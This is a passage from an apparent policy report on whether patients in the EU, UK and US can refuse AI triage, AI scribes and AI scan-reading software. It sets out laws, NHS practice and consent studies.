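The EU's AI Act mainly regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) observes that the Act focuses on the safety and quality of products and contains few rights for individuals. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, systems for triaging emergency patients, and many AI medical devices. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the benefits category covers other organisations only when they act for a public authority. A charity using such a tool to distribute its own funds would therefore not clearly be covered.

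Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system. The Act does not require staff to use this human override when a patient asks.

The Act also requires that people be told about some uses of AI. Since 2 August 2026, suppliers of systems that interact directly with people have had to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that this duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Under Article 26(11), organisations will also have to tell people when they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. Annex III is the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefit decisions and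 emergency triage.

Article 86 gives someone adversely affected by an organisation's decision the right to an explanation of the part an Annex III system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects but need not be solely automated, so the man in the third version of the care-allowance case might get an explanation that Article 22 would not give him. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device would not get one unless the system also appeared in Annex III.

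None of these is a right to refuse. A patient who learns that she is talking to a chatbot can end the chat, but the Act does not require the surgery to have a person answer the phone instead. Van Kolfschooten proposes a new right for patients not to be subject to automated medical decision-making, which suggests that the Act does not already provide one.

The Act might not cover the care-allowance program at all. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A simple points table could easily fit that description. The Act still covers some older technology, since its new classification codes include expert systems. But a claimant assessed by a crude formula may have fewer rights under the AI Act than one assessed by a sophisticated model, although Article 22 protects both.

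### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed much of this. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The postponed duties include human oversight under Article 14 and notice under Article 26(11).

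Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not mention it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, obligations that the regulation does not address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a claimant who asked for an explanation today would probably be told to wait.

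Some people will wait longer because the new rules generally apply to high-risk systems already in use when they start only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. An existing benefits system that nobody redesigns could therefore run for almost four more years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The Omnibus does not change Article 22, and the amended AI Act expressly preserves the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft from the member states' governments that appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). That draft was not final, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted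 on 1 July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

### The United Kingdom after February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it. The Act became law in June 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the new rules, an organisation may use most data to make significant decisions by solely automated means if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. These need either her explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest.

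The care-allowance claimant would therefore keep most of his protection in the UK, because his answers concern his health. A pensioner whose claim depended only on her income would lose the prohibition and have only the safeguards. The change may matter less in social security than elsewhere, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions. Neither claimant could demand a human decision from the start, unless the department relied on consent.

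The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and the caseworker with 150 signatures should not count as such involvement. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU. The Act also leaves unclear whether a report from a healthcare AI tool is a "decision" at all, a doubt that Redrup Hill and colleagues recorded in 2023. If a doctor reads the report and then decides on treatment, the report probably isn't a decision. A patient in England may get more help from the contract rules that keep her surgery's telephone line open, although these protect only her choice of how to contact the surgery.

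### The federal opt-out in the United States

For a short time, the US government promised its citizens an opt-out from automated systems. In October 2022 the White House published the non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Under the last of its five principles, people should be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative, "where appropriate".

Memorandum M-24-10, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024, required federal agencies to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights and deal with a human instead, where this was practicable. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to provide a prominent, accessible and convenient way to do so. The requirement did not apply to AI that agencies used only to detect fraud, and officials could waive it. The memorandum covered federal services such as veterans' hospitals and Social Security, but not private hospitals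 or the states' own benefit offices.

The opt-out lasted about four months as a government-wide requirement. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which does not require an opt-out. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and publish lists of their AI uses. Where appropriate, people affected by the AI's decisions should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, which preserves the *Blueprint*'s provision for reaching a human after something has gone wrong. An agency can still offer an opt-out, but a veteran who asks for one can no longer rely on the budget office's instructions.

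Under federal health privacy law, a patient may ask a hospital to restrict how it uses her record for treatment, but the hospital does not usually have to agree.

### State health-AI laws

State legislatures have been more active, and most of what they have passed concerns disclosure or human review.

Texas requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California's AB 3030 requires providers who use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information to include a notice and explain how to contact a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. In Texas, Rodriguez's patient, who finds out weeks later that an algorithm ruled out her cancer, would already have had a right to know about the algorithm, but no right to stop its use.

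The human-review laws mainly concern insurers. Under California's SB 1120, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually. Patients do not have to ask for the review, so these laws protect even those who know nothing about the software. They do not prevent the insurer from using AI to prepare the case, and a reviewer could still approve the AI's recommendation without examining it properly.

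The law rarely allows true refusal, but Illinois does in psychotherapy. A therapist there who records or transcribes sessions may use AI to help with the work only if the client has received written notice of the AI's purpose and agreed. The client can withdraw that agreement later. This opt-in is practical because therapists can write their own notes instead.

Some general privacy laws let people opt out of automated decisions about health care, but with wide exemptions. Virginia's law lets consumers opt out of profiling used for important decisions, including those about health-care services. It exempts state agencies and organisations covered by federal health privacy law, a group that includes nearly every hospital and insurer. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, also give an opt-out that extends to health-care services. They exclude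 medical information already covered by state or federal health privacy law, and a business can offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision instead of the opt-out. Disability law may also require a service to change its process for a particular disabled person.

| Regime | Notice or explanation | Human review or override | Refusal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consent law | Information that matters to the patient's choice; whether this includes AI is unsettled | None | Of the intervention, but not generally of the method of analysis |
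| EU: GDPR Articles 21 and 22 | Existence and logic of solely automated decisions | Review of permitted solely automated decisions | Prohibition in principle, with exceptions; a right to object that the service can override |
| EU: AI Act | AI interaction since August 2026; use in Annex III decisions from December 2027; explanation under Article 86, hard to use before then | Override by staff, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
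| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about significant solely automated decisions | Review on request | Only where the service relies on consent; prohibition with exceptions for health data |
| US: federal agencies under M-25-21 | Public lists of AI uses | Review and appeal, where appropriate | None required since April 2025 |
| US: state laws | Texas (diagnosis); California (AI-written clinical messages) | California and Arizona (insurers' denials of care) | Illinois (recorded therapy sessions); privacy opt-outs that exclude most health care |

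## Can a patient refuse algorithmic triage?

In English general practice, a patient can refuse to fill in an online form, but she has no clear right to keep her request out of the software behind it. A telephone call may still go through that software, depending on which product her surgery has bought and how the staff use it.

### From the form to the appointment

Suppose the 80-year-old woman with dizziness decides to use the online form after all. Products differ, but her request will typically go through four steps.

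1. Questions. She describes her dizziness in a text box or works through a questionnaire. Some products then select follow-up questions to suit her answers. The triage tool in the NHS App does this and may request photographs, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), an article on a health technology news site. Software determines the questions, and no member of staff has yet seen the request.
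2. Red flags. Many forms screen for symptoms that may need emergency care. The software company Accurx sells surgeries a form called Patient Triage, and Davies, in *Patient Triage*, a help page for its users, explains that a patient who reports a red flag cannot submit her request. The form advises her to seek urgent help instead. Again the software decides.
3. Urgency. Some products label a request as urgent or routine. Others pass it on unranked, and a doctor or receptionist decides how soon the patient needs attention.
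4. Booking or redirection. At most surgeries a member of staff offers an appointment, sends advice or refers the patient elsewhere.

It is less clear who makes the final decision with the NHS App tool. According to HTN, a clinician reviews a summary of the request before the patient hears back by phone or text. But NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, describes a tool that either directs patients to a service or gives clinicians the information to prioritise them. If so, the tool might send a patient to a pharmacy without a clinician seeing her answers.

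Final decisions in NHS triage remain subject to human review, and fully automated triage is not widespread, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation by Oxford University and the research institute RAND Europe. One exception is the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, where software allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinical intervention, according to MediWorld ME's *Revolutionary AI Smart Triage Transforms Patient Care*. The data protection rules on solely automated decisions could well apply there.

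Where staff do review requests, they may pay the software little attention. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish staff often only glanced at the AI tool's report and relied on the patient's own description of the problem. This might reassure a patient who fears that a computer will rank her, but not one who objects to the questionnaire. Staff review also can't help a patient who is stopped at the red-flag check, because the surgery never receives her request.

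### How many requests go this way

Patients in England submitted about 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026). Part of the increase followed a new requirement that surgeries keep their online forms open from 8am to 6.30pm. Requests rose by a fifth in a single month after it took effect, according to the government's *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients*. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, more respondents had contacted their surgery online than by phone. Not every online form uses AI, so the 8.3 million figure indicates use of the digital route rather than of AI triage.

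NHS England expects the App tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months of the July announcement, and all App users by April 2028. Its main evidence is a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. A shorter queue helps everyone who phones, including patients who refuse the tool.

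The 29% figure is hard to interpret, however. NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they switched from the telephone, or whether the practice's overall workload fell, according to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. An ordinary online form might have shortened the queue as much. The figure also doesn't show whether people who kept telephoning got appointments as quickly as App users. Many patients may keep telephoning, since only 49% of respondents in a Health Foundation poll cited by Pulse were willing to use the tool.

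A fuller study of AI triage at the same practice runs until August 2027, according to the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences at Oxford. If NHS England keeps to its timetable, the App tool will have reached its first 200,000 patients by then.

NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, which covers 2026/27 to 2028/29, also requires the NHS to make at least 95% of appointments available through the App "after appropriate triage". This target covers all care settings, not just general practice. Work was to begin in April 2026, with everything in place by March 2029. The target concerns how many appointments are available in the App, not how many patients use it, so a surgery could meet it and still let callers book the same appointments.

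### What protects a patient who refuses

NHS England promised in the July announcement that patients would still be able to contact their surgery by traditional methods. The GP contract for 2026/27 provides firmer protection. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, explains in *How will the new GP contract improve the experience* that surgeries must publish their opening times for walk-in, telephone and online requests, and keep each route open from at least 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays. Healthwatch adds that surgeries can't tell patients to call back the next day. They must respond to urgent requests the same day and, for other requests, confirm the next steps by the end of the next working day.

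The woman with dizziness can therefore insist on telephoning, and her surgery can't leave her without an answer for a week. But equal opening hours don't guarantee equal waits for an appointment, and none of the terms Healthwatch describes lets her keep her request out of the triage software.

Surgeries also have a lot to improve under the contract. In earlier research by Healthwatch, 66% of people wanted a choice between booking online, by phone and in person, but only 30% said their surgery always offered one, and 16% said it never did.

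A GP practice can keep its telephone line open and still steer callers away from it. NHS England's *West Midlands GP practices improve access by embracing technology and increasing appointments* (2025) describes a system that first tells callers about the practice's digital triage and directs them to the online form. Callers who stay on the line hear their place in the queue and can ask for a call back. This is fairly generous, since patients can refuse the form by not hanging up, but an anxious or deferential caller may take the opening message as an instruction.

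### When the telephone leads to the same software

In its April 2020 guide, NHS England told all practices to adopt total triage, with a single workflow for all requests, mainly to keep infection out of waiting rooms. Receptionists were to encourage callers to go online and could complete the form for those who did not use digital services. They were generally to avoid booking callers straight into appointments, because that would give patients less reason to use the online system. If someone came to the surgery to book, staff were to show them the process on a smartphone or kiosk.

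Under this blueprint, a patient could choose how to contact the practice, but the request still went through the triage system. The design was reasonable in that a doctor with every request in one list can compare patients by need, and nobody gains an advantage by being first on the phone at eight o'clock. A receptionist who fills in the form helps patients who cannot use a computer, but doing the same for patients who object to the system puts them through it anyway.

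One provision in the guide came close to a right of refusal. If no person was involved in a decision, patients had to know and agree, and had to be able to have the decision reviewed manually. This amounts to an opt-in for solely automated triage, which data protection law does not always require. But the guide also mentioned products that automatically redirect patients with red flags, and it did not explain when those patients would have agreed.

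Accurx's current product, by contrast, uses AI to generate follow-up questions when a patient submits the form herself, including through the NHS App. Davies notes that these questions do not apply to requests that a receptionist submits. A patient who telephones therefore avoids the AI questions without having to ask, though she may not know it, and the company could presumably extend the feature to receptionists later. The doctor also gets less detail about her request unless the receptionist asks good questions.

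The system in the Oxford study is closer to the 2020 blueprint. A trained receptionist will use the system on behalf of patients who cannot use the app. The software also draws on the patient's medical record and adds a score for how complex her health problems are. Telephoning would presumably not help a patient who did not want software to analyse her record.

NHS England has not settled which of these designs to use nationally. Its planning framework calls for a "unified access model" that uses AI-assisted triage through the App, with an "integrated telephony and in-person offering". If "integrated" means that receptionists enter every call into the AI tool, patients who refuse the App will still go through AI triage. If it means only that all requests join one list for staff to read, a caller could still avoid the AI.

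### Three surgeries and their ways of sorting patients

*Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to patients who avoid the form. The researchers spent about 600 hours observing staff and patients at three English practices over 15 months between 2022 and 2024. They also interviewed staff, traced the histories of patients with complex needs, and followed requests through a surgery by observing from two or three points at once. The paper uses invented names for all the practices.

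At the inner-city Metro Group Practice, patients could not avoid the online form, because receptionists entered every telephone and walk-in request into it. But the form only collected patients' own words. A doctor read and ranked the requests, sometimes more than 300 in a day, so patients who wanted human triage already had it.

The semi-rural Green Park Group also put all requests into one digital workflow, but its receptionists recorded calls and visits on their own template and tried to keep each patient's account intact. During the study, the practice dropped a product that took patients through a long questionnaire and automatically attached risk labels. Patients and staff had both found it frustrating. Patients could not have opted out of the questionnaire individually, but enough complaints helped get it removed.

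Only the Red Brick Practice, an urban surgery with 30,000 patients, let people book at the front desk without turning their request into a digital one. The researchers watched an older man with limited English struggle to explain himself there. Eventually he repeated the name of a care coordinator from his home country, who knew his history and arranged for someone to see him immediately. He probably would not have got as far with a form.

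But patients who went through Red Brick's receptionists waited much longer for an appointment than those who used the online system, which one of the doctors in charge called a "quick way in". As demand grew, the practice developed a two-tier service in which online patients got more efficient care and better continuity.

Red Brick therefore made it easiest to refuse the software but also penalised refusal most clearly. The other two practices avoided a two-tier system by putting every patient through the software. Which approach is better depends on why a patient avoids the form. If she can't use it, she is probably better off at Metro, where a receptionist can get her into the same queue as everyone else. If she objects to it on principle, only Red Brick offers her an alternative, and she has to wait longer for it. A surgery could reduce this penalty by reserving appointments for callers,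 though it would still need staff to answer the phones.

Some patients got a triage decision changed after it was made. One man, whom the practice had given a telephone appointment, came to the surgery and said he wanted a "real" one. A receptionist who seemed to know him ran upstairs to ask, and the doctor saw him shortly afterwards. He was lucky that the receptionist helped and that the doctor was already due to call him that afternoon. Patients who stayed online had less room to negotiate, because they could reply through the system only if the doctor allowed it.

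Doctors can ration appointments too, so a patient who refuses an algorithm because she thinks it will make her wait may still have to wait. One triage doctor gave a woman who contacted the practice twice a week a later appointment than the next one available, hoping that she would learn to manage more by herself.

Brenman and colleagues point out that the three practices they studied were relatively innovative and well staffed. Surgeries under more pressure may struggle to introduce digital triage while keeping the older routes open, so the penalty for refusing could be worse there. The fieldwork ended before the NHS App tool arrived and mostly concerned forms and rule-based questionnaires.

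### Patients who cannot use the digital route

Surgeries usually justify their telephone lines and front desks as help for people who cannot go online. Evidence about these people also matters for refusal, because they rely on the same alternatives as patients who could use the software but don't want to.

Wilson, Tolley and colleagues (2026), in *Under-served groups’ perspectives on mitigating digital exclusion within healthcare*, spoke to 29 people in North East England through interviews and focus groups. Participants included people on low incomes, people with hearing or sight loss, asylum seekers and older people. All had some kind of device, but twelve had never used technology for health care.

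Some participants had gone to their surgery in person to book an appointment, but the receptionist told them they had to telephone or use the online system. Participants who were hard of hearing described surgeries that took bookings only by telephone, which they could not use without help. One woman without internet access felt that she was "being forced into having the internet". Registering for the NHS App required photographic identification, and one asylum seeker could not provide her passport because the Home Office had it.

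A surgery that turns people away at the desk now seems to be breaking the 2026/27 contract. But patients can't rely on the contract unless they know about it, and a receptionist who says patients must book online sounds authoritative. One participant suggested adding a note to the patient's record to remind staff that the patient has no internet connection. A similar note could say that a patient does not want AI triage, but it would help only if staff had another way to handle the request.

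Most participants felt strongly that non-digital routes should always remain. Wilson and colleagues chose people at risk of digital exclusion, so the study cannot measure how often surgeries turn patients away, but it does show that an alternative can exist officially and be unavailable when patients ask for it at reception.

Refusing a tool also differs from being unable to use it. Services tend to offer help to patients who "cannot" use an app, as the Oxford study does. A retired engineer who can use the app but prefers to speak to a nurse does not obviously qualify. If surgeries reserve the telephone for patients who cannot use anything else, he may have to falsely claim that he can't use the app.

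### Trials and safety

A patient deciding whether to refuse AI triage would want to know whether it is safer or faster than the alternative, but there is little evidence from general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, 19 of which took place in emergency departments or hospitals. The three in primary care used invented cases or interviews, and none tested a system on real patients' data in routine general practice.

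Online symptom checkers range in accuracy from about 48% to 90%, according to Shaw and colleagues. A tool can send people to hospital unnecessarily or miss an urgent problem, and a patient has much more reason to fear the second mistake. Shaw and colleagues add that researchers still need to compare these errors with those that people make. A receptionist can also miss a stroke, so the software's error rate alone cannot show that a patient would be safer without it.

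Alamoudi and colleagues note that few studies report whether a tool's accuracy differs by age, ethnicity, language or income. They also find little monitoring of safety incidents after surgeries start using a tool. An older patient who describes her symptoms in an unusual way therefore has some reason for caution, even if the tool works well on average.

The best-known results from an English practice come from the Groves Medical Centre, where waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to three after it introduced an autonomous triage system (Griffiths, 2024, *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*). The product now works with the NHS App, according to Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*. The results are impressive, but they come from a single practice that also changed the length of its appointments. The share of requests that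 patients made by telephone fell from 88% to 18%, and the average wait for the whole practice does not show how long the remaining callers waited.

A randomised trial should provide better evidence. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), a trial registry entry, describes a plan to compare at least 20 practices that add AI triage to an online form called PATCHS with at least 20 that use the form alone. The AI uses what patients write to flag urgent and emergency requests. The trial mainly tests whether adding the AI reduces the proportion of these requests that practices complete late. It was due to finish in April 2026, and its results do not appear to be out yet.

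Even a clear result would leave the question of refusal largely open, because both groups consist of patients who used the online form. The trial excludes anyone who has opted out of sharing anonymised data with the researchers, but the registry entry mentions no way for a patient to opt out of the AI triage itself. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* warns of a similar gap in research on AI interviews with patients, where examining only completed conversations will miss the people who gave up, needed help or chose to speak to staff.

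## Can a patient refuse AI note-taking and AI diagnosis?

A patient can usually refuse an AI scribe, because the doctor can switch it off and type the note instead. Refusing the software that analyzes her scans is much harder, because it often runs before she meets anyone who could switch it off, and she may never learn that it exists.

### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

The doctor starts a recording on a phone or computer at the beginning of the visit. Speech recognition software transcribes it, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a structured note. The doctor then corrects this draft and puts it into the patient's record. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) shadowed or interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto. Most of the products these doctors used wrote the note after the visit.

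Doctors need to correct the AI scribe's drafts. One doctor's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. Another doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer, and the note omitted the cancer because neither of them had needed to mention it.

The earlier a patient refuses, the more she keeps out of the system. If the clinic announces the scribe in a booking message or on a poster, she can decline before she sees the doctor. More often she first hears of it when the doctor asks her permission at the start of the visit. She can also agree and then ask for a pause. A family doctor at the Cleveland Clinic recommends this for sensitive subjects, according to Ruppelt, Anthony and Farmer, in *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*

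If a patient withdraws halfway through a visit, somebody still has to delete what the AI scribe has already recorded. After the visit she can ask the doctor to discard the draft note, or check the filed note for mistakes, but by then the software has processed everything she said. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, does not keep the audio, according to Permanente Medicine's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. But Ruppelt and colleagues warn that scribe companies may use data from a visit to improve their software without telling the patient, and that they have more freedom to do so once they have removed the details that identify her.

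Promising to delete the recording does not answer every objection. One of the Toronto doctors promised this to a man with a very sensitive problem, but the man still wanted the scribe off. The doctor thought the man didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him".

Some patients never get the chance to refuse. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* points out that emergency patients may be intubated or confused, and that hospitals have not yet settled how to handle consent to recording for such patients.

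### What patients agree to when they know more

Whether patients agree to AI note-taking depends heavily on what they are told about it first. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a pilot at New York University's health system, including a survey of 103 patients who said a doctor had already used an AI scribe at one of their visits. After a brief description of the technology, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. After a fuller description, which covered the AI features, data storage and the involvement of a company, only 57 (55.3%) did.

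The fuller description combined several kinds of information, so the study can't show which of them put people off. The information about the company is a likely reason, since 77 of the patients were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe but 61 did not want its maker to have their data.

These patients answered through a research app, with no doctor waiting for a reply. All of them spoke English and came from a single health system, and about four in five were college graduates. The study had no separate comparison group, so it can't rule out that being asked a second time made some people more suspicious. But a fall of 26 percentage points is large, and suggests that a doctor who gives only the brief description will get agreement from a fair number of patients who would refuse if they knew more.

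Most doctors will probably still give the brief description. One of the Toronto doctors needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute appointment to explain the scribe to a new patient, and could not confidently answer questions about where the data went. Lawrence and colleagues therefore recommend a two-step opt-in, in which the clinic sends the details before the visit and the doctor confirms the patient's decision in the room.

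### Why hardly anyone refuses at Kaiser Permanente

Fewer than 0.5% of patients at Kaiser Permanente refused the AI scribe, according to a *NEJM Catalyst* paper by Tierney and colleagues, cited by Lawrence and colleagues. *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (Feldheim, 2025) reports that 7,260 Kaiser Permanente doctors used scribes at 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. If the refusal rate applies to visits, that means fewer than 13,000 refusals.

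Part of the difference from New York comes from how the clinics asked for consent. Lawrence and colleagues describe Kaiser's procedure as standard notification, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* adds that patients could read a one-page handout and that doctors obtained consent before using the tool. This seems closer to the brief description than to the fuller one. But 18% of the New York patients refused even after the brief description, so a lack of information cannot explain the whole gap.

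The setting probably explains more of the difference between survey answers and patients' choices. A patient who refuses has to disappoint someone whose help she needs, while a survey respondent disappoints nobody. One of the New York doctors asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Many patients are glad to do their doctor a favour, and some like having a doctor who looks at them instead of at a keyboard.

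Doctors also choose whom to ask. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" to guess which patients would dislike the scribe, and some in Toronto did not mention it at very sensitive appointments. These patients go without the scribe but are not counted as refusing it. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports a pilot in which clinicians used a scribe at 66.7% of 8,100 visits, with individual clinicians' rates ranging from 30% to 89%. Neither the institution nor the software company recorded why clinicians left the scribe off at the other visits, so nobody knows how many of those patients had refused.

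Other counts of refusals are also low, though less precise. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these users, 63% routinely asked for consent, and 89% of those who asked said that no more than 10% of patients declined. These are doctors' estimates, and "10% or fewer" covers both Kaiser's rate and one twenty times as high. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small palliative care pilot in which two trainee doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead.

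More than a third of the British users did not routinely ask patients for consent. One said a scribe was no different from a dictation machine, for which she had never sought consent either. Another relied on notices around the practice. A later survey of 598 British GPs found 40% using scribes, according to Medical Economics (2026), so more patients now face this situation.

The share of patients who say in surveys that they would rather not have an AI scribe is much higher than the share who refuse one. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 patients at Stanford Health Care after visits at which the doctor had used a scribe and the patient had been free to decline it. Most (73.6%) were happy for the doctor to use it again, but 18.9% would not like that. The survey excluded patients who had refused a scribe,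 so the share of all patients who would rather not have one may be higher.

A much smaller survey, of 55 patients in the waiting room of a fracture clinic in England, produced a similar figure (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*). Twelve patients (21.8%) preferred that the clinic not use a scribe at all, and 24 (43.6%) wanted the doctor to ask every time. Among patients aged 60 and over, 8 of 21 preferred no scribe, compared with 4 of 33 younger patients, though these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

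So perhaps a fifth of patients would rather not have a scribe, but most of them accept one anyway. Kaiser's figure is good evidence that few patients will object aloud, but a poor guide to how many mind. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* makes a similar point about cameras on hospital wards, where recorded consent was also very high. Such records show that staff documented a "yes", but they don't show what patients thought.

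### Who writes the note after a refusal

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents relevant to AI scribes, issued by regulators, governments and health services. Only 13 dealt with scribes directly. Several of these give patients a way to refuse. Few specify who writes the note after a refusal, whether the doctor gets a longer appointment, or what happens to the time the scribe was supposed to save.

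The rules vary considerably from place to place. Prince Edward Island's health authority gives clinicians a script for telling patients "you can say no" and that refusing will not affect their care. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires that patients who refuse or withdraw consent receive the "same or similar level of care", but does not say who should do the extra work this takes. Saskatchewan's commissioner comes closer, saying that clinics should obtain express written consent and check whether staff are available to take notes by hand if a patient withholds it.

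NHS England emphasises informing patients. It wants organisations to be "transparent about how information is used and shared", which is a weaker demand than Saskatchewan's written consent. It also asks them to monitor whether some groups hesitate to seek care because of AI scribes. A count of refusals would miss these people because they never reach the consulting room.

Atiku excluded advice from professional associations such as the British Medical Association, so doctors may have more practical guidance than these documents suggest. If a patient refuses an AI scribe, the doctor usually writes the note, as Ruppelt and colleagues tell patients to expect. This makes a scribe much easier to refuse than a triage tool.

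Estimates of the extra work vary widely. Kaiser's doctors saved an estimated 15,791 hours in a year, according to Feldheim, or only about 22 seconds for each of the 2.6 million visits. In the pilot with 8,100 visits, clinicians with the scribe spent an average of six minutes on each note, while colleagues outside the pilot spent 14. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the scribe may not account for all eight minutes. A clinic could spend even eight extra minutes on the occasional patient who refuses, but it would struggle if a fifth of patients refused.

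Refusal may also become more awkward as doctors come to depend on scribes. One British GP told Blease and colleagues that he would probably have to leave the NHS because the tool was being withdrawn. A New York doctor who types badly said he needed a scribe. Patients can still ask such doctors to type, but that is a bigger request than it was a few years ago.

But doctors have their own reasons to keep writing notes by hand. The British GPs reported that scribes made more mistakes when several people were in the room, the patient had a complicated history, or the consultation was not in English. When a patient with a heavy accent asked a New York doctor whether the scribe would understand him, the doctor did not know, so she or he left it off. As long as scribes fail in cases like these, clinics need doctors who can manage without them, which also helps patients who refuse on principle.

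### When a scribe starts to diagnose

Patients are more comfortable with AI taking notes than with AI helping to treat or diagnose them. In the New York survey, 63.1% were comfortable with AI producing a routine note, 42.7% with it supporting treatment plans, and 30.1% with it supporting diagnosis. A patient might reasonably accept an AI scribe because she thinks it will only write down what she says.

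AI scribes sometimes do more than take notes. A New York doctor described a scribe that gave a patient a diagnosis the doctor did not think the patient had. Atiku points out that a product may begin by transcribing speech and later add summaries, billing codes or referral letters. NHS England regards software that summarises a consultation as probably a medical device, because summarising goes beyond transcription.

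A patient who agreed to a scribe last year may not have agreed to what it does today. Manitoba's guidance lets patients change their consent over time, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting them accept a scribe at routine visits but refuse it at others, such as mental health assessments. Letting a patient accept the transcript but refuse the suggested diagnosis would be a small further step, but it would work only if the doctor could turn off the diagnostic function and keep the transcription.

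### Software that reads the scan first

When a hospital scans a patient's head, the images go to a digital archive and join the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. Triage software checks the images as they arrive for a few urgent problems, such as bleeding in the brain. If it finds signs of one, it flags the scan and moves it up the queue. The radiologist, who may never meet the patient, opens the scan with the flag already attached.

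Nobody needs to ask the patient anything during this process. If she tells the receptionist or the radiographer that she does not want AI, the hospital needs a way to mark her request so that the software skips her images, and it may need to do this for several products. AI may also have helped construct the images, which is the difficulty Hatherley raised about equipment.

Even if the hospital can exclude her scan from the software, the software can still change how long she waits. Suppose ten scans are waiting and hers is third. The software flags two of the seven behind it, and they move to the front, so hers is now fifth. This happens whether or not the software reads her scan. But because she refused, the software will not move her scan up if she has a bleed.

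McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, describe a further danger. Radiologists who are used to the software may take an unflagged scan to be less urgent, or even to show nothing serious. A patient who refused the software could then be worse off than before the hospital bought it, when no scans were flagged and nobody drew conclusions from a missing flag.

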